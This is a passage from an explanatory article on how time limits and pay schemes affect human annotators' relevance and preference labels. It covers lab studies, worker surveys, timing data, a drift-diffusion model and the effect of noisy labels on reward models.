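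In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) ran a similar test in a laboratory. Forty-eight participants, nearly all students, each judged 120 newspaper articles as relevant or not. Everyone worked with time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds and could answer early. For half of the articles, they saw only the paragraph that an algorithm had picked as most relevant.

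| | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full articles | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Accuracy, excerpts | 72% | 71% | 73% |
| Average time, full articles | 9.3 s | 14.1 s | 21.4 s |
| Average time, excerpts | 8.7 s | 10.4 s | 12.7 s |
| Irrelevant articles judged relevant | 30% | 26% | 23% |

Neither the time limit nor the excerpts significantly affected accuracy. The published version, *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), had 60 participants and also found no significant loss of quality.

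But the type of error changed. With less time, participants wrongly accepted more irrelevant articles, a highly significant difference. They also found slightly more of the relevant ones (68% with 15 seconds and 64% with 60), although that difference could be due to chance. The two changes partly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. If hurried people share a tendency to answer "relevant", adding more votes won't correct it.

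The experiment also had no group without a time limit. In an earlier laboratory study on the same topics, which Rahbariasl cites, participants spent 27 seconds per document and were right 82% of the time. Those participants judged different documents and had to pass a qualification test, so the gap in accuracy may have nothing to do with time.

### Limits short enough to cause errors

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) set a pace that made mistakes inevitable and then corrected for them. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched a stream of 100 images, each on the screen for 100 milliseconds, and pressed the space bar whenever they saw a target such as a dog. The researchers told them in the instructions that they would miss some targets.

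People took an average of 378 milliseconds to react in a calibration test, so a few more images go by before a worker who sees a dog presses the key. A single press therefore doesn't show which image the worker meant. The researchers' model spreads the credit for each press over the recent images in a bell-shaped curve that peaks about 400 milliseconds before the press. Each worker sees the images in a different random order, so the dog image has different neighbours each time. When the model adds up the credit from several workers, the dog image gets some from nearly every worker, while its neighbours get much less. Images whose total passes a chosen cutoff get the label "dog".

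In the conventional method, three workers spent 1.7 seconds each on an image, or 5.1 seconds in total. Five workers watching the stream spent half a second per image in total, which was about ten times as fast. With both methods, 97% of the images that received a label were labeled correctly, but the stream method found 81% of the target images, compared with 96% for the conventional method. With ten workers per image, the stream method also found 96% and was still five times as fast as the conventional method.

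Krishna and colleagues also tested short texts. Workers looking for articles on a given topic had 2 seconds for each article of about 105 words, compared with 14 seconds at their own pace. They found 81% of the relevant articles with the time limit and 94% without it.

The method fails when target images appear more often than about once every 400 milliseconds, because the model can no longer match presses to images. It also works poorly when workers have to notice that something is missing. When the task was to react to images without a dog, workers found only 31% of them at 100 milliseconds per image. Raising this to 90% required slowing the stream to 500 milliseconds per image, which made the method only twice as fast as the conventional one.

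Preference annotation doesn't meet these conditions. Every pair needs an answer, and the time an annotator takes varies far more than the time needed for a simple reaction to a picture. Pooling several workers' answers also assumes that one answer is right for all of them, which may not be true for matters of taste.

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, limited viewing time so that everyone would spend about the same time on a task and a flat fee would give them about the same hourly wage. They recruited 30 workers on Prolific to identify the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 100 milliseconds, 1 second or 2.5 seconds, depending on the worker's group, and only then could the worker answer.

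Accuracy was 88.3% with a 100-millisecond limit, 97.8% with 1 second and 96.0% with 2.5 seconds. The researchers suggest that boredom may explain the small drop at the longest limit, but with ten people in each group it could also be chance. They had no untimed group, so they compared their results with an older dataset in which people sorted blurrier images into broader categories, such as frogs and trucks. The 1-second group's accuracy was similar to that dataset's, but the tasks were so different that this is weak evidence that a 1-second limit does no harm.

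### Do workers dislike time limits?

Lim and colleagues also concluded that workers prefer shorter limits, but their evidence for this is weak.

After the task, workers completed a standard questionnaire about positive and negative emotions. Positive scores exceeded negative ones by the most in the 100-millisecond group. But each worker experienced only one limit, and the questionnaire asked how they felt in general, not what they thought of the task. The reported test statistic of 737 is also impossible for 30 independent people, because the maximum would be 29.

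In written comments, six of the ten people in the 100-millisecond group said the images went by too quickly, while four of the ten in the 2.5-second group wanted to move faster. Lim and colleagues recommend letting workers answer before the limit expires.

Rahbariasl's participants are a better guide because each tried every condition. They found full articles with a 15-second limit the hardest to judge and excerpts with a 60-second limit the easiest. In the published version, excerpts with a 60-second limit also gave the best experience. They judged those excerpts in about 13 seconds on average, so they could work quickly without a tight limit.

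### Why a limit can do no harm

A time limit may mostly remove idle time. In Maddalena's untimed experiment, the mean time per judgment was almost twice the median because a few judgments lasted up to ten minutes, probably while the worker was doing something else. A 30-second limit would cut these short without affecting most judgments. This explanation fits Rahbariasl's results less well. The 15-second limit expired in only 18% of judgments, yet the average time was about half that with a 60-second limit, so participants probably sped up even on articles they finished in time.

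Time limits may also have helped workers concentrate. Lim and colleagues cite research by Walczyk and others in which mild time pressure improved students' reading comprehension and severe pressure harmed it. In the drift-diffusion model, better concentration would raise the drift. Since accuracy depends on the product of threshold and drift, a 25% increase in drift exactly offsets a 20% reduction in the threshold. The careful annotator from the earlier example would still be right 73% of the time on the close pair but would need 15 seconds instead of 23. None of these experiments measured attention directly, so better concentration remains a possibility.

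A time limit may be long enough that extra time would barely improve accuracy. In *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein gave workers different amounts of time for common tasks and plotted how the error rate fell as the time increased. Workers took about 11 seconds to find a spelling error in a sentence when they had no limit, but could do it well in 5.5 seconds.

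Other studies recorded how long people took without imposing a limit, and their results also suggest that accuracy levels off:

- In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020), labels were significantly worse when workers spent less than 90 seconds on a task, but spending longer than that made no difference.
- In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), slower workers found slightly more of what they were looking for in videos (a correlation of 0.23), but their positive answers were hardly more reliable (0.04).
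- In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, and the tweets they disagreed on took about as long as the others. However, they also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which may be a sign of inattention.

These workers chose their own pace, so the fast ones may have been more skilled or had easier items. Lim and colleagues make a similar mistake. They argue that time limits do little harm on hard images because people in the older dataset usually took longer on the images they got wrong, but those people might have made even more mistakes with less time.

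All three explanations become less likely when workers gain by hurrying. In *Beyond monetary incentives*, Feyisetan and Simperl (2019) ran timed contests in which workers labelled names in tweets and only those near the top of a leaderboard were paid. The contests produced labels twice as fast as an untimed version, but they warn that quality might suffer for some kinds of annotation. The pay scheme changed along with the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much either mattered.

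### What an unchanged average can hide

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop on close pairs. Suppose annotators weigh two answers for a fixed time and then pick whichever the evidence favours. With 60 seconds, the drift-diffusion model gives an accuracy of 78% on close pairs (a gap of 0.1) and almost 100% on clear pairs (a gap of 0.6). With 15 seconds, accuracy is 65% on close pairs and 99% on clear ones. If one pair in ten is close, average accuracy falls only from 98% to 96%, even though accuracy on close pairs falls by 13 points. Rahbariasl's average accuracy also fell by two points.

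The clearest evidence that time limits affect some items more than others comes from experiments with very short displays. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, the share of target images found fell by 5 percentage points for dogs (from 99% to 94%), 16 for people riding motorcycles (99% to 83%) and 15 for people eating breakfast (89% to 74%). Of the images the method missed, 72% were unusual examples of their category. A dataset built this way would contain too many familiar breeds of dog and too few rare ones, however many images it had.

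Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern. On 16 photographs in which the dog looked small, accuracy fell from 95% at 1 second to 69% at 100 milliseconds, a much larger drop than the average. They also counted Yorkshire terriers and cairn terriers as one breed in their overall accuracy figures, because workers found them so hard to tell apart. Those figures therefore leave out the finest distinction in the task, where a time limit might have mattered most.

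The evidence is inconclusive on whether the effect of time limits depends on how hard a document is to judge. Maddalena reports that showing documents for 25 to 30 seconds worked best on most topics, but suggests that limits may suit general topics better than technical ones. In Rahbariasl's experiment, accuracy on the hardest topic, radio waves and brain cancer, was 68% with 15 seconds and 67% with 60. On the use of dogs in law enforcement, a topic of average difficulty, it was 67% with 15 seconds and 75% with 60. Each of these figures comes from only about 320 judgments, too few to show a pattern. Rahbariasl also sorted the articles into easier and harder ones, with accuracy ranging from 57% to 86%, but did not report how the time limit affected each group.

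### From one document to two long answers

In all of these experiments, people judged items one at a time against a question they already knew. Someone checking whether an article is about railway accidents can stop at the first paragraph that describes one. An annotator comparing two long answers can't safely stop early, because the second answer may be better or the first may contain an error further down. They also have to remember one answer while reading the other.

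Excerpts are harder to use for the same reason. An algorithm can find the paragraph that best matches a search topic, but the sentence that makes one answer better than another could be anywhere in either text. An excerpt that omits that sentence could make two clearly different answers seem close in quality.

Reading also takes a much larger share of the time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes. At 250 words a minute, reading both stories once takes 3.6 minutes, and a 30-second limit would stop the annotator 125 words into the first story.

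The annotators also differed widely in speed. The fastest had a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. At that pace, the fastest must have read at least 500 words a minute, even if the ratings took no time. A seven-minute limit would have interrupted the slowest annotator on almost half of the pairs, while giving the fastest nearly four times as long as they usually took.

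## What is known about haste in language-model preference annotation?

Many people who rate AI answers for a living say they have too little time to do it properly, but it is much less clear whether this makes their labels worse. The direct evidence consists of workers' accounts, records of how long annotators took, and a large experiment in which people checked AI-generated annotations.

### Expected times and timers

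Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for their 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents worked for 28 companies that supply labour to AI developers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated language-model answers or compared search results side by side, while others did related work such as writing content.

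69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason, and 33% did so every week.

These percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The researchers tested the survey on union members and then spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints had more reason to answer. Some of the figures also conflict, with independent contractors making up 23% of respondents in one place and 19% in another. The survey is good evidence that some large employers set tight expected times, but weak evidence of how common this practice is.

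In the interviews, a former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described tasks that involved reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback, with an expected time of five minutes. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,250-word essay would take all five minutes, leaving no time to grade it or write feedback. On some projects, tasks expired after an hour, and workers were not paid for expired tasks. A rater at another company recalled a manager telling staff that they would lose their jobs if they didn't complete tasks faster.

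Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes a similar job that included reviewing AI output. The software timed each task, used the times to score performance, and reassigned the task if the worker took too long. Salomons had worked in government, where a team would delay a launch for weeks to fix a bug, and found it strange to put arbitrary time limits on work that needs accuracy.

Skipping or reassigning tasks also affects who supplies the labels. The annotators who run out of time may be the more careful ones, as in the gambling experiment by Kocher and colleagues, and the dataset then contains only the choices of faster annotators.

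### Time pressure under hourly pay

Some data workers still earn a piece rate. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story by the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. To make $15 an hour, she would need to finish a task every 12 seconds at the lowest rate, or every minute at the highest. Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates.

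Many current jobs advertise an hourly rate instead. The commercial job board AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026 (*The AI Training Rate Card*). Rates for specialists reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity was $15 an hour.

A timer can create pressure to rush under hourly pay too. One Telus worker, who reviewed videos for Google, believed that the company paid for time on a task only up to the expected time. A three-hour video might have an expected time of five minutes, so a worker who spent ten minutes on it would be paid for only five.

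The table shows how this rule would affect a wage of $14 an hour, which another Telus rater said was the most the company paid.

| Minutes spent | Pay for the task | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.70 | $14.00 |
| 5 | $1.17 | $14.00 |
| 7.5 | $1.17 | $9.33 |
| 10 | $1.17 | $7.00 |

Unlike a piece rate, this rule gives workers no benefit for finishing in three minutes instead of five, and if tasks are scarce they may earn more by using the full five. It penalizes them only on tasks that need longer than expected, which in preference annotation would mostly be close pairs and long texts.

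Employers could reduce this problem by checking only a worker's average time, instead of limiting the time for each task. The careful annotator from the earlier example needs about 13 seconds longer to decide a close pair than a clear one, and could then make up that time on the clear pairs.

A Bloomberg investigation found that people rating answers from Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, sometimes had only three minutes for each answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In April 2025, workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Gemini, demanded fairer pay and job security. The company declined to comment to The Nation (2025).

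Mercor, which recruits contractors for OpenAI and Anthropic, requires them to install time-tracking software. According to Futurism, a spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was to make sure they weren't cutting corners, and that some had used AI to rate AI answers. Someone who does this can spend a plausible amount of time on each comparison without weighing the answers at all.

### Unpaid time and missing training

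Workers can also go unpaid while they wait for tasks. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when none were available. A worker with the median 29 paid hours a week would earn $435 at the median wage. If that worker also spent eight unpaid hours waiting, they would earn less than $12 for each hour at the computer. They may then feel more pressure to earn as much as possible when tasks do appear.

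Among respondents, 26% said they weren't paid for training, and 53% said they weren't paid for the tests they took to qualify for work. One rater said that employers "suggest" training rather than require it so that they don't have to pay for it. Unpaid training gives workers a reason to skim the guidelines. More than 80% of respondents said that at least once a month they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

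Poor training could lower accuracy even if nobody hurried. In the drift-diffusion model, misunderstanding the guidelines would lower the drift rate, so a time limit that suits a well-trained annotator would be too short for a poorly trained one. When workers complain that they can't be accurate in the time allowed, poor training may be partly to blame.

### Response times in a preference dataset

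Timing records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) analysed response times in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between language-model answers. Four annotators from a pool of 227 judged each comparison, and two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field. The researchers hoped to train reward models on the assumption that people answer faster when their preference is stronger.

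The researchers used agreement among the four annotators as a proxy for the strength of a preference, which they could not observe directly. A clear preference counts as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0. The agreement score is the total for one answer minus the total for the other, divided by four. If two annotators clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.5. If all four clearly prefer A, it is 1.

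| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Time and agreement, all annotators together | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement, within each annotator | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement, within each annotator and among texts of similar length | −0.05 |
| Time and text length, within each annotator | +0.47 |
| Text length and agreement, within each annotator | −0.07 |

The within-annotator figures are medians. Annotators answered slightly faster when agreement was stronger, but the correlation was −0.08, so differences in time account for less than 1% of the differences in agreement. Text length accounts for about 22% of the differences in time. Longer texts also had slightly weaker agreement, so the small link between time and agreement is partly due to length, which is why it is even weaker among texts of similar length.

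The recorded time also covers more than the choice itself, because MultiPref's annotators rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, said how strong their preference was and gave justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues think that this extra work probably hid the relationship between time and preference strength, and that datasets with a simpler task might show it more clearly.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one person prefers an answer. If two annotators love an informal answer and two hate it, the score is 0, even though all four found the choice easy.

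### How much of a correlation should we expect?

The drift-diffusion model can show whether a correlation of −0.08 is surprisingly low. Suppose again that half of the pairs are close (a gap of 0.1) and half are clear (a gap of 0.5). The table gives the correlation between time and gap size, first for decision time alone and then with reading and form-filling time added, which has a standard deviation of one minute.

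| | Decision time only | With reading and form-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator (threshold 5) | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hasty annotator (threshold 2.5) | −0.22 | −0.02 |

Even for decision time alone, the correlation is far from −1, because noise makes some decisions on the same pair take much longer than others. Once reading time varies by a minute, the careful annotator's correlation weakens to about the level in MultiPref. This annotator follows the model exactly, so the MultiPref result is compatible with the model.

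A weak correlation between response time and how close a pair is could come from long texts and complicated forms, from hurried decisions, or from both. The hasty annotator spends only about two seconds longer on close pairs than on clear ones, so their response times barely indicate which pairs were close.

Kaufmann and colleagues offer one hint that fast annotators may be less careful. When they trained a reward model to treat fast choices as strong preferences, without allowing for differences between annotators, it did worse on one test than a model trained on random rankings of strength. They suggest that consistently fast annotators may have given poor labels, which the training treated as especially strong preferences. But they also suggest that text length may be the cause, since this method treats choices between long texts as weak preferences.

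### Pauses and personal speed

Researchers often clean up timing records before analysing them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to make a simple choice between two long answers. This figure excludes times unusually far from the median, to reduce the influence of breaks. The exclusion makes the figure more representative of active work but can also remove real deliberation, especially on close pairs.

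Data cleaning can also hide haste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, accompanied by a failed attention check or showed other abnormal behaviour. Removing bad data is sensible, but anyone who studies only the remaining judgments will underestimate how often annotators are careless.

An annotator's speed is also hard to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the slowest annotator took almost four times as long per pair as the fastest. The researchers found that every annotator kept a steady pace over the 60 pairs, and took this as a sign that nobody was rushing erratically. The steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but an annotator who skimmed every story from the start would also keep a steady pace.

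Better records could separate some of these explanations. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded participants' gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while they read one or two AI answers. Such data could show whether someone reached the end of both answers and how long they spent rereading them before choosing. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on this step and ask at least three questions, so the study provides little evidence about how people read in a hurry.

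### Checking AI-generated annotations

Unlike MultiPref, the task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had correct answers to compare with the annotators' choices. The researchers asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check one figure against each of ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them themselves so that they could control the errors.

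Everyone received a flat £1.95 for the task. Participants spent about nine minutes on the tables, averaging 71 seconds on each of the first three and 48 seconds on each of the rest. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

Time and accuracy were unrelated in the simplest analysis, with a correlation below 0.04. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. But when the researchers divided participants into four groups by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, the slower groups were more accurate.

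Several things could explain the difference. A correlation can be sensitive to a few people who left the task open while doing something else, but the second analysis just places them in the slowest group. The adjustments may also matter, because some of these characteristics were related to accuracy.

Slower participants also marked more figures as wrong, so they missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, rejecting every figure would score 57% and accepting every figure 43%. The slower groups' higher accuracy could therefore come partly from a greater tendency to say "wrong", and not only from closer checking.

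More time would not have helped with every error either. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. Someone who misunderstands a rule can look at a table for another minute and still get it wrong. The same could happen to a preference annotator who compares two technical answers without knowing the subject.

The researchers did not randomly assign time limits, but they varied two other things that could affect effort. One was a bonus of £0.75, offered to half of the participants if they finished in the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference to accuracy. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect to earn only 7.5 pence from it. Beck and colleagues suggest the bonus may have been too small, or that participants were already doing their best.

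Half of the participants also had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors, but their accuracy didn't fall because they also raised fewer false alarms. The result shows that people avoid an answer that takes extra work. Preference annotators might do the same if only some answers require a written justification.

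### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned deadlines or pay schemes to people comparing language-model answers, though one may have gone unnoticed. Some studies use both time limits and piece rates without varying them. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) paid annotators for each pair of answers they compared and gave them a two-minute limit. The researchers expected payment per pair to encourage careful work, but the earnings model in an earlier section predicts the opposite unless errors are costly. Since everyone worked under the same terms, the results can't show which prediction is right.

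The other evidence can't fill this gap. Workers can report that they hurried, but they can't say which of their choices they would have changed with more time. A short time in the records could mean a hurried choice or an easy one. The experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closer, but participants chose their own pace, and the slower ones may have been more conscientious in other ways. Experiments in which people judged dots, snacks or documents did vary the time allowed, but most of the tasks take only seconds.

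A basic test could be small. Suppose a deadline turned careful annotators into hasty ones, lowering their accuracy on close pairs from 73% to 62%. With about 285 independent judgments under the deadline and 285 without it, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. At $1 per judgment, the low end of Lambert's estimate, the test would cost about $570.

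The calculation assumes that the researchers know which answer is better. If they instead use one earlier, unhurried choice by the same annotator as the reference, that choice will be wrong 27% of the time. Haste would then lower agreement with the reference only from 61% to 56%, and detecting that drop would take about 1,500 judgments in each condition. Collecting several unhurried judgments of each pair would give a better reference but cost more.

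Finding out which pairs show the largest loss of accuracy would take far more data. In the model, the loss is 15 points at a gap of 0.2 and 11 at a gap of 0.1. To detect that four-point difference with the same reliability, researchers would need about 3,400 judgments for each combination of gap and time limit, or nearly 14,000 in total, even if they knew the better answer in every pair.

The effects of pay are harder to test than the effects of deadlines. Software can switch a timer on for some pairs and off for others, so researchers can compare each annotator's timed and untimed work. A pay scheme has to last long enough for people to adjust to it, so researchers would probably need to vary pay by session or by annotator, and recruit enough annotators that differences in individual speed average out.

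## What do hasty labels cost the reward model?

Developers train a reward model on thousands of labels, so one wrong label matters little. The model needs to score better answers above worse ones, and it mostly still does if all annotators hurry equally. Haste does more damage when some annotators take less care than others, when some pairs get less care, or when hurried annotators make the same mistakes.

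### When everyone hurries equally

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score difference of 2bv for each pair, as explained earlier. If all the annotators are hasty (threshold 2.5) instead of careful (threshold 5), every difference halves, but the answers stay in the same order. The difference falls from 1 to 0.5 at a gap of 0.1 and from 4 to 2 at a gap of 0.4.

A developer who uses the scores only to pick the best of several answers would therefore make the same picks. In reinforcement learning, the scale of the scores matters because developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model moves too far from its original behaviour. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling this penalty, so the language model changes less than intended. The developer can correct this by halving the penalty.

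All of this assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, chance errors can put two answers in the wrong order, and hasty labels make this more likely.

### When some people or pairs get less care

Suppose every pair is labeled by an equal mix of careful and hasty annotators. Their average accuracy is 68% at a gap of 0.1 and 93% at a gap of 0.4, which gives score differences of 0.74 and 2.61. The second gap is four times the first, but its score difference is only 3.5 times as large. This distortion is mild and doesn't change the order.

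The reward model can rank answers in the wrong order if annotators take less care over some pairs than others. For example, a long answer might be better than a reference answer by 0.2, and a short answer better than the same reference by 0.15. If annotators hurry when judging the long answer but take care with the short one, the reward model learns a difference from the reference of 1 for the long answer and 1.5 for the short one. It then ranks the short answer first, although the long one is better. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not correct this.

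Collecting more labels also doesn't remove errors that annotators share. In the earlier example, hurried annotators leaned towards a longer answer, and only 45% chose the better one. The reward model would score the better answer 0.2 below the worse one, and extra labels would only make that estimate more precise.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways that reward models can allow for differences between annotators. One multiplies the score difference by a separate number for each annotator, which is equivalent to giving each person their own threshold. This suits hurried annotators, who still get very clear pairs right. The other gives each annotator a fixed probability of reporting the choice that the scores imply, and assumes that they otherwise report the opposite. It suits people who sometimes click without looking, because it predicts errors even on obvious pairs.

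Neither method helps when the same person is careful on one pair and hasty on the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead adjusts the scale for each comparison to counter biases that annotators share. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability of a reversed label from the content of the pair, and gives distraction as one possible cause. Factor-BT, a model reviewed in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), corrects for known irrelevant features such as an answer's position on the screen. Length is harder to correct for because the extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

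### How much one label reveals

The drift-diffusion model also shows how much a developer can learn about the value gap from one label, which statisticians measure as Fisher information. With n labels, the standard error of the best estimate is about 1/√(n × information per label), so more informative labels give a more precise estimate.

If P is the probability of a correct choice, one label carries P(1 − P) units of information about the log-odds of that choice. The log-odds are 2bv, so they rise by 2b for each unit of v. Information scales with the square of that rate:

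Information about v = 4b²P(1 − P)

Sawarni and colleagues show that the same quantity determines how precisely a simple linear reward model can learn from choices. Near a tie, P is 0.5, so a careful label carries 25 units of it, and a hasty one carries 6.25. The standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.02 with a hundred careful labels and 0.04 with a hundred hasty ones.

The careful annotator also deliberates four times as long on a near-tie, for 25 seconds instead of 6.25, so both annotators provide one unit of information per second of deliberation. If people could take in the items instantly, a developer could learn as much from many hasty labels as from a few careful ones. People can take in images almost instantly in the rapid labelling described earlier, but with long answers, every new label requires someone to read them first.

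The table adds 30 seconds of reading to each label and assumes that the developer pays for all of the annotator's time.

| Value gap | Information per careful label | Information per hasty label | Careful, per paid second | Hasty, per paid second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.455 | 0.172 |
| 0.1 | 19.7 | 5.9 | 0.370 | 0.163 |
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 0.214 | 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.042 | 0.076 |

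When two responses are nearly tied, careful labels provide about 2.6 times as much information per paid second as hasty ones. The ratio falls to 2.3 at a gap of 0.1 and to about 1 at a gap of 0.29. At larger gaps, hasty labels provide more information per paid second.

Less accurate labels can give more information about the size of the gap between two answers. At a gap of 0.4, the careful annotator picks the better answer 98% of the time, so the labels look almost the same as they would for a much larger gap. The hasty annotator is wrong 12% of the time, and this error rate gives a better idea of how large the gap is. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better would still prefer the careful label.

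These figures support taking more care with close pairs. With 30 seconds of reading, the threshold that yields the most information per paid second is about 7.5 at a gap of 0.1 and about 2.75 at a gap of 0.4. The case for care is stronger when texts are longer. With four minutes of reading, careful labels near a tie provide 3.7 times as much information per paid second as hasty ones.

This result comes from the model, not from measurements of real annotators. It assumes that the developer knows the threshold and that everyone sees the same gap. If tastes differ, several quick opinions from different people may be worth more than one careful opinion. Annotators also don't know in advance which pairs are close.

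### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers have tested reward models by adding errors to their training labels. To compare these experiments with haste, we can calculate what share of careful labels, flipped at random, would reduce accuracy as much as halving the threshold does. That share is 25% near a tie, about 24% at a gap of 0.1, 10% at 0.4 and 5% at 0.6. If half of the pairs have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 0.5, it is about 12% overall.

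In 2023, Dubois and colleagues used AI models to simulate 13 annotators and reversed 25% of their training labels. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained language models to score highly on it. The language models' answers improved at first, but with further training the answers got worse while the scores kept rising. The same happened with human labels, but not with labels from a single, more consistent GPT-4 annotator.

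People also compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. They preferred the model trained on the noisy simulated labels 43% of the time, no better than the 44% before this training. The model trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50%. The model trained on human labels did best, at 55%, even though human annotators were much less consistent than GPT-4. Consistency is therefore only part of what makes labels useful, and the human labels probably matched the judges' tastes more closely than GPT-4's did.

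Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, varied the error rate more systematically by randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Wu trained two sizes of reward model and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when the smaller model had about 16% wrong labels and the larger one had 33%. Accuracy changed much less. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss.

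Wu treats the smaller score differences as a loss of signal, but a smaller scale is harmless in itself, as the threshold example shows. Changes in the order of answers are better evidence of damage. The smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were reversed, and of 20% when 30% were reversed. Some of these changes might have occurred between any two training runs. At 10%, accuracy fell so little that the original model must have been right on only about 54% of the pairs that changed, so it had been close to guessing on most of them.

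More worryingly, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, even though Wu's errors were random and did not favour longer answers. Length is probably easier to learn than quality when labels are noisy, so random mistakes by annotators can still produce a systematic bias in the reward model.

To see how this affects a language model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to choose the best, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the error rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. But every reward model scored its own choices higher when it had more answers to choose from, so its scores did not reveal the problem.

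Wu also reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear pairs left most of it intact. In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed the preferred answer in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. This agrees with the derivation above, in which close pairs carry the most information. But the experiment exaggerates the harm that haste would do, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Ordinary haste moves accuracy on close pairs towards 50%, but not below it unless annotators share a bias.

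Other results also suggest that reward models tolerate moderate random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25% of labels with random ones, which is similar to reversing about one label in eight, since random labels are right about half the time. The average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models seemed robust until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed.

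These experiments may underestimate how much labelling errors harm a reward model, because their starting data already contain many. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. *RLTHF* (2025) estimates 25% for HH-RLHF, based on how often the labels differed from the predictions of a reward model trained on them. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, Wu's random reversal of 10% would have raised the error rate only to 30%, because some reversals would have corrected wrong labels.

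*RLTHF* also shows that a reward model can correct some of its own training data. The researchers reversed the labels that contradicted their reward model's predictions, and language models trained on the altered labels performed better. They attribute the original errors partly to annotators' heavy workload, which could cause errors through haste or fatigue. A label can also contradict the model's predictions because the annotator had unusual taste.

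### Removing inconsistent annotators

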